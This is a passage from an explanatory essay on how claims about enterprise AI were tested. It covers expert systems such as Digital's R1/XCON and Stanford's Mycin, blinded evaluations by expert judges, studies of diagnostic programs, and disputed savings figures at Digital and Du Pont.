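# How enterprise AI claims were checked, from expert systems to frontier models

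## Expert systems, neural-network monitors and the ways a claim can be checked

Enterprise AI is software that companies, hospitals and public bodies use for work that would otherwise need trained human judgement, such as diagnosing a fault or watching a machine for signs of trouble. Vendors have sold it since about 1980, and in-house teams have also built it. Both have usually justified it with a claim, such as that the program matches the experts, saves millions or predicts breakdowns. Buyers, researchers and regulators have checked these claims in several ways, from watching a demonstration to commissioning an audit, and the methods differ widely in what they can establish. Expert systems and neural-network monitors dominated the first decades, and they fail in different ways.

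### How the programs work

An expert system applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to the facts of a case. Suppose a program for a heating plant has two rules: if the pump is on and the flow is low, then the line is blocked; and if the line is blocked and the filter is over six months old, then replace the filter. A technician enters that the pump is on, the flow is low and the filter is nine months old. The program applies the first rule and records that the line is blocked. It then applies the second rule to that new fact and the filter's age, and recommends a new filter. Many commercial systems instead worked backwards from a possible conclusion, asking the user for facts that would support it. Either way, the program can list the rules it used, and a specialist can read the list and object to a step.

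The rules usually record what experts do but not why it works. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explained in *Expert Systems* (1986) that Mycin, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on treating infections, linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease produces its symptoms. They added that such programs often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. In the heating plant, a half-closed valve lowers the flow, as a blocked filter does. If no rule mentions valves, the program will still recommend a new filter, and a tester who tries only blocked filters will never discover the error.

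A neural-network monitor learns from recorded data what normal operation looks like, rather than using a specialist's rules, and then flags, estimates or predicts a condition. The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose an engineer has six months of readings from a healthy motor. For each reading, the network computes the motor temperature from the load and the room temperature. The training program compares the result with the recorded temperature and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. After training, the network might give 61°C for a motor at 70 percent load in a 22°C room. A sensor reading of 62°C would not raise an alarm, but 69°C would, because the gap exceeds the limit the engineer has set, perhaps five degrees.

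The alarm means only that the motor is running differently from how it ran in the recordings. A summer hotter than any in the recordings can trigger it, while a fault already present during the six months of recording counts as normal. A specialist can't read the network's weights the way they would read a rule, so anyone checking a monitor has to compare its output with what happened.

### From company prototypes to frontier models

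According to Shadbolt's *Expert systems* (1989), expert systems split off from the rest of AI research in the late 1970s. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation was testing a prototype that configured customers' orders, and the oilfield firm Schlumberger had a prototype for petroleum exploration ready to test. Researchers then found that Mycin was still useful without its medical knowledge, as an empty "shell" to which other people could add their own rules, and vendors were soon selling shells for personal computers. After Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981, Britain put £350 million into its Alvey programme.

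Expert systems achieved much less than people expected. Shadbolt counted six landmark early systems, of which four never got beyond the prototype stage. The systems that succeeded in Britain were more modest. The AI researcher Alan Bundy told a 1987 conference that a typical success was a program with fewer than 100 rules that ran on a PC and diagnosed faults in one piece of specialised hardware.

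Neural-network products came to market in the 1990s. Computer Associates, for example, promoted its Neugents as able to predict computer failures. After 2010, vendors sold AI alarms to hospitals and AI detection systems to schools and other sites with security concerns. The broadest claims now come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include capability claims, that a system can do a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions, and safety claims, that a system will not cause a stated harm or that a safeguard against that harm works.

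### The parts of a testable claim

Bobrow and colleagues preferred to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks, and thought it a waste of effort to argue over whether it deserved the word "expert". Present-day AI evaluation takes a similar approach. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents one or more specific tasks. A buyer also needs to know how well a product works where it will be used and how it compares with what it replaces.

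A vendor might claim, "Our AI predicts server failures before they happen." Almost nothing could refute this, since a single correct warning in ten years would make it true. A buyer could test a version like the following.

"Version 3.2 of the monitor will run at its factory alarm settings on the 400 database servers in the buyer's main data centre from January to June. It will warn the regular operations staff of at least 70 percent of unplanned shutdowns, between one hour and one day ahead, with no more than one false warning per server in that period. The existing temperature and disk-space alarms catch 40 percent of unplanned shutdowns."

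| Part of the claim | Question it answers | In the rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which program, with which settings? | Version 3.2, factory alarm settings |
| Task | What must it do? | Warn of an unplanned shutdown one hour to one day ahead |
| Population of cases | Which cases count? | 400 database servers, January to June |
| Metric | Which numbers decide success? | Share of shutdowns with a warning; false warnings per server |
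| Comparator | Better than what? | The existing alarms on the same servers |
| Conditions of use | Where, and in whose hands? | The buyer's data centre, regular operations staff |

The metric needs both numbers because a vendor can improve one by worsening the other. A monitor that raises an alarm every hour misses nothing but gives many false warnings. Even a limit of one false warning per server allows 400 in six months, about two a day, which a buyer may decide is too many. The parties also have to agree on a reference standard for deciding which warnings were right. Here it could be a shutdown log, kept by people who do not see the warnings, with a definition of "unplanned" that everyone accepted before January.

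Sales literature tends to understate how much the software version matters. In February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Investigators suspected a 0.0001 percent error in how the radar software represented time, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Corrected software reached the base a day too late. A statement about how well "Patriot" worked that week therefore covered two versions of the software.

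### Kinds of check

A demonstration shows that a system can produce a result at least once, under conditions its maker chose. It can make a technology look better than it is, because a vendor can rehearse the one case that works, or worse than it is, because the demonstrator was built with too few resources. Shadbolt described British firms that told a lone employee to build a convincing demonstrator without the resources to do it, then concluded from its failure that expert systems were immature.

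Validation tests whether a system does its intended job, usually on cases where the tester has a reference standard. Xerox did this with Pride, an expert system for designing the paper path inside copiers. Before any engineer relied on Pride, its developers ran it on designs from past and current projects. In one test it found flaws in an engineer's design and proposed a new one that avoided them. A field trial tests the system where it will be used and under real working conditions, so factors such as speed and ease of use also matter. Bobrow and colleagues remarked that a program that slows an expert down is worse than useless, however good its answers. Schlumberger's first exploration program was too slow and unwieldy, and the company had a new version by 1983.

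Sanjay Mittal, one of the three people who reported Pride's success, had also helped to build it. His involvement does not make the report wrong, but such involvement is the reason for third-party verification, in which someone other than the developer or the buyer confirms that a claim is true. Buyers are excluded because a manager who has spent the budget on a system also has an interest in its success.

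An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It covers only what the auditor examined, and an auditor may review records and procedures without running the software. In certification, a body issues a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard, generally on the basis of tests or an audit. A certificate is useful to people who have no time to read the evidence, but because they haven't read it, they can easily assume the certificate shows more than it does. These checks can overlap. For example, a certifier may rely on the result of a field trial run by an outside laboratory.

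Software engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a program or chip conforms to its specification. In the 1980s, scientists at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER and presented what they said was a mathematical proof that the design matched its specification. Journalists called the chip failsafe and mathematically perfect. According to MacKenzie, computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, then challenged the claim of proof, and a businessman who had licensed the technology sued, but his firm collapsed before the case was heard. Even a flawless proof would not have shown that the specification described what a given buyer needed.

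### Judging whether a test resembles real use

A test covers some cases, but the buyer wants to know about others, such as next winter's shutdowns or those in another building. The result applies to those cases only if the test resembles actual use in the ways that matter, and someone has to judge whether it does. The sociologist Trevor Pinch made this argument in a 1993 paper on testing. Marres and Stark, in *Put to the Test* (2020), summarise the paper's guiding idea as an analogy in which tests are to technology as experiments are to science. Scientists who dislike a result can question whether the experiment was a proper one, and engineers and customers can do the same with a test. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch apply what they call the experimenter's regress to technology. People judge whether a test was sound partly by whether it gave the right result, but they need the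 test to find out what the right result is.

MacKenzie studied this problem in nuclear missile testing, most fully in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States tested its land-based missiles by firing them from California at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, they would have flown north over the Arctic with live warheads. The country had once fired a missile and detonated its live warhead, in Operation Frigate Bird in 1962, but the Partial Test-Ban Treaty of 1963 ruled out a repeat. So every published accuracy figure relied on extrapolating from one ocean route to routes that no missile had flown.

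Missile accuracy is usually given as the circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land. This measures scatter, but its use in war planning also assumes little bias, or consistent shift of the whole pattern away from the target. Suppose tests over the Pacific give a radius of 200 metres, but an unmodelled effect on the northern route shifts every shot by 300 metres. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve in every direction, about one warhead in six will land within 200 metres of the target, instead of one in two. More flights over the Pacific would measure the scatter more precisely but would not detect the shift on the northern route.

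Critics pressed this objection in the early 1980s. Defenders replied that they could apply the results to the new route using their models of gravity and instrument error. The accuracy figures rested on instruments, models and shared conventions about what counts as adequate testing. An opponent who rejected a convention could reopen the question, though MacKenzie did not conclude that the figures were fictions. He also noticed a pattern in who doubted them, which he named the certainty trough. The people who produced the measurements knew their weak points, committed users of the missiles were more confident, and outsiders who opposed the whole program doubted most. If the pattern holds for commercial software, the engineer who tested a product is a better guide to its uncertainties than a satisfied customer.

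A similar dispute arose over missile defence tests that their designers could have made harder. In the American trials that Spinardi examined in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (2008), the defenders typically knew what the target was, when it would come and from where. The target carried a satellite-positioning transmitter or a radar beacon, and the decoys looked different from it in infrared. Even so, interceptors hit the target in only one of the three attempts made in 1999 and 2000. The Pentagon's test director told Congress that such early trials were meant to help the developers learn, were constrained by range-safety limits, and could not support a decision to deploy. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it hardly justifies citing them as proof that the system worked. Spinardi found that after the government deployed the system anyway, the need for public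 successes pushed the programme towards less demanding tests.

Using a system in practice does not always settle whether it works. Supporters and critics of Patriot drew opposite conclusions from the same events over Saudi Arabia and Israel, although later assessments judged its performance very poor. Testing can also change how a system is used. Marres and Stark criticise the older studies for examining only what happens within the test, and point out that trials in streets, hospitals and online platforms alter those settings. For example, nurses who know that a new alarm is on trial may answer it faster than they will a year later.

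AI researchers now debate resemblance in their own terms. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects to giving language models tests designed for people. In its personality-test example, models' answers do not group together as people's do, which limits what a score can predict. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evidence supports only a specific inference, from a given result to given unobserved cases under given conditions, and never a benchmark or a system in general. By that standard, six months of good results from the invented server monitor would be decent evidence about the same 400 servers in the autumn, weaker evidence about web servers in another building, and weaker still about version 4.

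## Tests against expert judgement: Digital's configurer and the medical programs

Developers of expert systems usually validated them by having specialists judge whether the program's output on a set of cases was right, so the specialists' opinion served as the reference standard. This method suits work that has no answer key, such as choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. A good result shows that the program satisfied those specialists on those cases, but not that the specialists were right or that the program would do as well on other cases.

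*Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (Miller, 2002) lists three roles for experts in a test, taken from a paper by Hripcsak and Wilcox. Experts can write down the correct answers, grade the program's answers, or work the cases themselves so that their answers can be compared with the program's. Digital Equipment Corporation used its experts only as graders. The Stanford team behind Mycin, the program that advised doctors on infections, also compared the program with humans and learned a good deal more.

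### R1's fifty orders

Digital let its customers combine computer parts freely, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out where about 90 components would go in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. In December 1978 it turned to Carnegie Mellon University, which built an expert system called R1 (later called XCON at Digital) for one computer model, the VAX-11/780.

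McDermott, who built R1, described its development in *The Formative Years* (1981). By April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed and suggested that an adequate version would take four or five months. After some discussion, he wrote, this "somehow became a commitment" that by the end of September R1 would configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly and be easy to correct where it failed. He delivered it a day and a half early, and by then it had about 750 rules.

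In October and November, Digital tested whether R1 was good enough to replace human experts. The company gave it the 50 most recently booked orders, and a team of six experts examined the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48, or 58 hours in all. After each batch of ten, they sent faults in the rules to McDermott and faults in the component descriptions to a Digital engineer. The two men fixed them, and R1 reran the failed orders with the next batch.

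The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than the human configurers worked out. McDermott had reported in *R1*, a short conference paper from the year before, that the program configured all the resubmitted orders correctly after the repairs. The experts were extremely impressed. They thought R1 would probably do better than people, because people's attention lapses, and the company decided to put it into regular use.

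Taking the most recent orders was a good choice because it kept anyone from picking easy ones, and an hour per order is a serious inspection. If the 12 mistakes fell on 12 different orders, R1 got 38 of 50 right the first time, or 76 percent, just over what McDermott had promised. The comparison with people was much weaker. The experts knew they were grading a program, and they had no orders configured by people to grade alongside R1's. R1's work would have been hard to disguise anyway, since its diagrams were far more detailed than a person's.

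### Problem reports from the plants

Digital began using R1 in an assembly plant in January 1980. The person who had drawn up the VAX configurations there became its "supervisor" and checked each diagram before the technicians used it. In the spring the company introduced a form for reporting problems, and between May and December the plants filed forms on about 40 percent of the orders processed. This disturbed many people, who had expected after the validation that R1 would soon be configuring at least 90 percent of orders correctly.

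A form meant only that someone believed R1 had made a mistake. An engineer investigated each one, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong description of a component in the database;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- an error in the order data that someone had typed in;
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

In the test, R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, an error rate of 24 percent if each order had at most one. The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 37 percent. A program that fails on one order in ten would make 12 or more errors in only about one in 300 such tests. In the plants, three of the five causes lay in the program or its data. If each cause produced a fifth of the reports, those three account for three-fifths of the 40 percent, which is also 24 percent of orders. On that assumption, R1 went wrong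 roughly as often in the plants as in the test, and the first-run result would have been a close forecast.

The exact match is luck, and the calculation rests on several assumptions. The test figure would be lower if two mistakes fell on the same order. The field figure depends on each form containing one problem and on supervisors noticing and reporting every mistake, including those in details they had never worked out by hand. R1's task also became harder during the period as orders grew more complex. McDermott's group rewrote the program in early 1980, cutting it to about 500 rules, and repairs continued all year. Still, only a large error in these assumptions would bring 24 percent down to 10.

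The people who expected 90 percent had a reason, since McDermott and the engineer had repaired all 12 faults and R1 then made no mistakes on the orders it had failed. But how much those repairs helped depends on how many other faults there were. If R1 had only 12 faults, each affecting one order in 50, repairing them all would have brought the error rate to zero. If it had 300 faults, each affecting one order in 1,250, repairing 12 would have left 288 and lowered the error rate only from 24 to 23 percent. Either program could easily have made 12 mistakes in the test. With about two mistakes per batch, nobody could have seen whether they were becoming rarer.

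The field record favours the long list of rare faults, since the problem reports led to about 100 additional rules by the end of 1980. McDermott reached much the same view, writing in retrospect that R1 had encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer". He had sounded more confident in the conference paper, which described R1 as of June 1980, a month after the count of problem reports began. There he wrote that R1 had "true expertise" and that its configurations were "consistently adequate". To his credit, McDermott himself reported the 40 percent figure.

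The other two causes, bad input and misunderstandings, made up about two-fifths of the reports, equivalent to 16 percent of orders. McDermott mentions neither in his account of the 1979 test. They arise when many people use a program in a hurry, so six experts examining diagrams at an hour apiece would have had little chance to see them.

A complaint from a plant manager in July 1980 exposed another problem. The experts had graded R1 on the task its designers had set, which differed slightly from what the plants did. When an order lacked a necessary part, R1 added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. The plants instead assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use R1's diagrams for incomplete orders, which made up about 20 percent of the total. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital fixed the problem in less than a month's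 work by having R1 configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

R1 did become dependable. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Polit wrote that the program had grown to 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 system Digital manufactured in the United States. He also wrote that Digital "learned the hard way" that an expert system needs specially trained people to maintain it. The 1979 test neither supports nor undermines Digital's separate claim about savings from XCON.

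### Repairing a program during its own test

Repairing R1 between batches was legitimate because finding and fixing faults was part of the purpose. McDermott argued that experts reveal much of what they know only when they see a program make a mistake, so developers have to build such programs by correcting their mistakes. He valued the plants' report forms for the same reason, as a way of testing R1 continuously. He also told people at Digital that R1, like any expert, would always make some mistakes, and suspected that many of its supporters had not understood this.

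This is a sound defence of the procedure, but it is a mistake to read the rerun as a measure of quality, because a rerun after repairs shows only that the repairs worked on that order. The first run shows how the program handles a new order.

The Mycin team separated testing from revision more strictly, making no changes to the program while it worked through the test cases in their main study. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the same project, warns that a new rule can cause errors in cases that a program used to handle well, and recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after every change. This protects against breaking those cases unnoticed, but a perfect score on the library is no evidence of how the program will handle unfamiliar cases. Language-model developers have a related problem when test questions appear in the training data.

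Developers sometimes revise the experts' answers as well as the program. *Analysis of Results* describes tests of a program that diagnosed heart disease. After each run, its developers reviewed the cases it had failed and revised its knowledge, some of the experts' diagnoses, and their own rules for interpreting a diagnosis. A better score could have come from any of these three changes. To separate their effects, the developers ran the original knowledge base again on the same cases, and it got 141 of 242 right, or 58.3 percent. They acknowledged that this method was approximate, but it gave them a baseline for judging the changes to the program alone.

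### Mycin and the blinded judges

The Mycin team tested their program three times, and each later study corrected faults in the one before. In the first, which Edward Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They approved just under 75 percent of it. Some critics objected that the judges, like the program, came from Stanford. The second study therefore used ten judges, five of them from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts. Some judges took more than a year to return their forms. Approval was again about 75 percent.

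The team found this discouraging, because they had wanted Mycin to score at least 90 percent before doctors used it on patients. But they did not know what score a human specialist would get. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

The third study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It tested Mycin on the cases of ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how Mycin worked chose the cases from hospital records and summarised each one up to the start of treatment. Mycin, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student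 each prescribed for every case from these summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then acted as judges. For each case they wrote their own prescription and rated the ten others, presented in random order and in a standard format. Nobody told the judges that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A judge could rate a prescription as equivalent to his own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the table counts the first two as acceptable.

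| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

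Mycin had the highest score, though it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings in 80. The eight ratings of each prescription are not independent tests, since they concern the same patient. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but some difference was likely with a medical student in the group, and the result does not establish that Mycin was better than the specialists. They wrote more cautiously that Mycin "compares favorably" with the specialists. It seems fair to say that Mycin equalled Stanford's specialists on difficult meningitis cases, although ten patients is thin evidence even for that.

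Mycin's approval rate of 65 percent was higher than the Stanford faculty's average of 55.5 percent, though it would look poor without that comparison. In the earlier studies, the team had set a target of 90 percent, which their own colleagues probably couldn't have reached.

### How far the judges agreed

The judges often disagreed. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* compared every pair of judges and found that two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription, acceptable or not, 59 percent of the time. The judges accepted about 54 percent of all prescriptions, and random verdicts at that rate would agree about half the time. The analysis looked for rival schools of thought and differences in leniency among the judges, but neither explained much of the disagreement.

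Individual judges weren't entirely consistent either. In 15 of the 800 ratings a judge rejected a prescription identical to his own, and in 22 more a judge rated identical treatments differently. This was probably because the forms also showed the doses, which the judges were supposed to ignore when rating the choice of drug.

Disagreement of this kind moves everyone's score towards the middle and makes good and bad prescribers harder to tell apart. It can also decide an individual result. In one case Mycin prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the judges. The other four had added a second drug and rated Mycin's choice unacceptable. One more vote would have given Mycin a majority in eight cases instead of seven.

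The same analysis also estimated how each judge would have scored as a prescriber, since most of the judges' own prescriptions matched one that the other judges had rated. The judges averaged about 70 percent, and four of the eight scored higher than Mycin. This put Mycin somewhere in the middle of a group of nationally recognised authorities on meningitis. That is still impressive for a program, but it is a different claim from the one in the journal article, which had compared Mycin only with people at Stanford.

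The identity of the germ, which laboratory tests eventually established, would have been a flawed reference standard. Mycin's prescriptions covered the germ in all ten cases, but so did the treatment the patients received, partly because their doctors had often prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs together. In six cases the doctors gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. A standard based only on the germ rewards overprescribing, and it penalises a sensible doctor when the cause is one nobody could have expected. The Mycin team therefore counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where both were wrong.

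Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing who wrote an answer. Judges who share a company's views about what makes a good answer can still favour its product without knowing which answers it wrote. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a 2020 study of a diagnostic program from the British company Babylon, also hid from its judges whether a list of diagnoses came from a doctor or the program. But two of its three judges were in-house general practitioners, whereas Mycin's judges came from outside Stanford.

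### Why Mycin never entered routine use

The meningitis study measured the quality of Mycin's advice after someone else had collected the facts and typed them in. A doctor on a ward would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Mycin ran on a shared research machine that slowed when busy, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team did not try Mycin on the wards because they knew doctors would probably reject it, for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

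Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so few felt they needed help. Funding to extend the program was hard to find, two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and the computer scientists wanted to work on a better design. The team stopped developing Mycin in late 1978. The blinded study, published the next year, listed the program's up-to-date knowledge as one reason for its success. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made much of that knowledge obsolete.

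The team's next program, Oncocin, helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and its designers began by studying how information moved through the clinic. It replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand, and using the program took them five to seven minutes. It went into limited use at Stanford in May 1981. Mycin's good evaluation results had not helped get it onto a ward, but they let the team rule out bad advice as the obstacle.

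### Four commercial programs and 105 hard cases

By the 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic programs that produced a ranked list of possible diseases from a patient's findings. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested four of them: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 hard-to-diagnose cases involving actual patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary provided by the program's developer, and the experts drew up their own list of reasonable diagnoses.

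The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggestions were relevant. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. No program was best on every measure, so a vendor could have chosen a measure to suit its product.

Each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. Strict grading against the experts' original lists would have counted these as errors. Experts who write an answer key in advance will leave things out, so it is sensible to have them review the program's apparent errors, provided they review its apparent successes just as carefully.

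All these percentages depend on the choice of cases. Berner and colleagues chose hard ones, as the Mycin team had. Yu and colleagues explained that consecutive admissions might have been too similar to test either Mycin or the doctors properly. That is reasonable for comparing prescribers, but it means neither study estimates how often a program would be right in routine use. Digital did estimate this for R1, by testing it on 50 consecutive orders.

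*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 review, combined the results of many studies and found that Meditel retrieved the correct diagnosis in 81 percent of cases, Dxplain in 68 percent, QMR in 64 percent and Iliad in 62 percent. The studies of Iliad varied so much that the confidence interval runs from 38 to 86 percent. The combined figure for Isabel, a newer program, was 89 percent. But when *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* tested Isabel and another program on three new sets of cases in 2022, the programs recognised the experts' diagnosis only about half the time. A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure for such a product needs to know which patients it came from.

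Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but they had not tested whether physicians could do this. A doctor might pick out the one useful idea in a long list, or might follow a bad suggestion and abandon a correct diagnosis. Miller argued in his editorial that the real question is whether a user does better with the system than without it. He also wanted evaluators to use experts' opinions only where no objective standard exists. For diagnosis, he suggested following patients until they met criteria set in advance, and dropping those who never did. This would give firmer answers but exclude some of the most puzzling patients, for whom doctors most want help.

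Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) came closer to testing Miller's question in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*. They had 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, use a diagnostic program on written cases. The cases came in three sets of eight and varied in difficulty and in how much useful information the program was likely to provide. The study measured what doctors do with a program's suggestions, but a doctor working through a written case has no patient waiting and no laboratory results to retype.

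## Reported savings and how many systems stayed in use

Companies that built or bought expert systems seldom tested them as carefully as the Mycin team did. Managers wanted to know whether a system was worth the money, so its supporters reported how much it saved. A few researchers later asked whether the systems were still in use. Both measures reflect things that a panel of experts can't grade, such as whether the staff wanted the program's answers. But a savings figure depends on a guess about what the company would have spent without the program, and a company can drop a good program for reasons unrelated to its quality.

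### XCON's $25 million and $40 million

The best-known savings figures of the period concern XCON, the program that configured Digital's computer orders. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a magazine article from about 1987, put the savings at $25 million a year. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, gives the same figure and a count of 80,000 orders processed by 1986. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a recent blog post, gives $40 million a year for 1986.

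None of these accounts identifies who calculated the savings, what alternative they were measured against, or how much upkeep, if any, was deducted. The estimates almost certainly came from inside Digital, since nobody else had full records of its orders, staff and mistakes. Barker and O'Connor, members of Digital's own team, also wrote a retrospective on the project's first decade, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). Digital had a commercial interest in a favorable estimate because it sold computers to people who built AI programs. Polit, who worked there, wrote that XCON had suddenly given Digital the image of a leading practitioner of AI. Other vendors had an interest too, because XCON was for several years, according to *Time*, the only commercial expert system that companies could use to gauge the technology's worth.

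The two figures may differ without anyone having made a mistake. The larger figure may include savings from XSEL, a companion program that helped Digital's sales representatives put together orders and then passed them to XCON. Or someone may have estimated the saving on one order and multiplied it by the number of orders, so the total would rise whenever Digital sold more computers, even if XCON got no better.

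Saved wages alone are unlikely to explain the $25 million figure. XCON handled its 80,000 orders over about six years. Even if half of them fell in the busiest year, $25 million would come to $625 an order. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would pay for about 21 hours of a technical editor's time on each order, but the six experts in the 1979 test inspected most orders in about an hour. Much of the saving would therefore have to come from avoiding mistakes, such as shipping computers with parts missing. Those mistakes have real costs, but to estimate the saving, someone had to decide how many mistakes people would have made on orders they never configured.

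### The alternative and the upkeep

According to Polit, technical editors did this work by hand before XCON, and they had become a bottleneck. Without XCON, Digital would probably not have left the bottleneck alone for seven years. It might have given its editors better checklists, or sold more of its computers in standard packages. The obvious way to value XCON, by the cost of a larger office of editors doing the same job in the same way, leaves out such changes.

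Suppose a manufacturer spends $2 million a year configuring orders with an expert system, including the cost of the staff who use it and the mistakes that still get through. Keeping the program up to date costs another $2 million. The table compares the program with three alternatives.

| Without the program, the company would have... | Yearly cost of doing so | Saving before upkeep | Saving after upkeep |
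|---|---|---|---|
| kept the old office, enlarged for today's orders | $8 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| added checklists and a second reader | $5 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| sold fixed packages and lost a few customers | $3 million | $1 million | a loss of $1 million |

The program does the same work in every row. A supporter who assumes the old office and ignores upkeep will report a $6 million saving, while a sceptic who assumes fixed packages and deducts upkeep will report a $1 million loss. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what the company would otherwise have done, which an outsider can hardly judge without knowing the business.

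XCON took a lot of work to maintain. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program by then had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new language it had developed to make maintenance easier.

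Even so, XCON probably paid for itself. Fifty maintainers at $100,000 each, probably a high guess, would have cost $5 million, a fifth of the lower savings figure. Digital's decision to rewrite the program is better evidence than either published figure, because after seven years the company knew what XCON cost to run and chose to spend more on it. But the decision doesn't show how much XCON saved, since it would have made sense at either $10 million or $40 million a year.

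### Du Pont's small systems

The most influential collection of savings figures was *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped create expert systems, and the book described more than twenty companies that had adopted them. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked.

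Specialists read the book more critically. In *Book Reviews*, published in a technical journal, one of four reviewers picked out two statements about the chemical company Du Pont. An executive there said that the seventy systems in routine use had returned seven times the money spent on them. A typical system, according to the book, took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. Another reviewer put Du Pont's total at more than 200 systems, with a return of about $10 million over four years.

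These numbers are hard to reconcile. Two hundred systems saving $100,000 each would save $20 million a year, twice what Du Pont had reportedly gained in four years. Seventy systems would fit that total much better if most were recent. For example, 5 systems running in the first year, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 70 in the fourth would have saved $10.5 million altogether. If so, most of the 200 had not yet saved anything, either because they were new or because they were little used. Yet Ed Mahler, who directed Du Pont's AI programme, told Time that the company had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990.

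If the sevenfold return compares one year's saving of $100,000 with the cost of a system, that cost was about $14,000. This is believable for a month's work, a personal computer and some software, but it leaves little for maintenance. Someone on $75,000 a year who spent one day a week updating the rules would add $15,000 and cut the return by about half. Du Pont's systems may have needed less upkeep than that, since many were tiny compared with XCON.

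The figures came from the people promoting the systems. The most favourable of the four *Book Reviews* praised the book for showing how "champions" won over their managers by presenting a system in terms of the company's business goals. A champion who needs next year's budget has an incentive to compare the system with the most expensive alternative. The $100,000 may still be accurate, and a program that takes a month to build can pay for itself even if it saves only a tenth of that. The total is the weak point, because it repeats any exaggeration in the typical figure for all seventy systems.

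### Measuring the effect inside a company

Few researchers tried to check such effects themselves. In *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, Sviokla (1989) studied MUDMAN, a program that the oil-services company N.L. Baroid used to analyse drilling mud. Crews pump this fluid down a well to carry cuttings out and control the pressure. Sviokla compared how the company managed mud before and after it had the program, using 25 interviews, five day-long visits and many company records.

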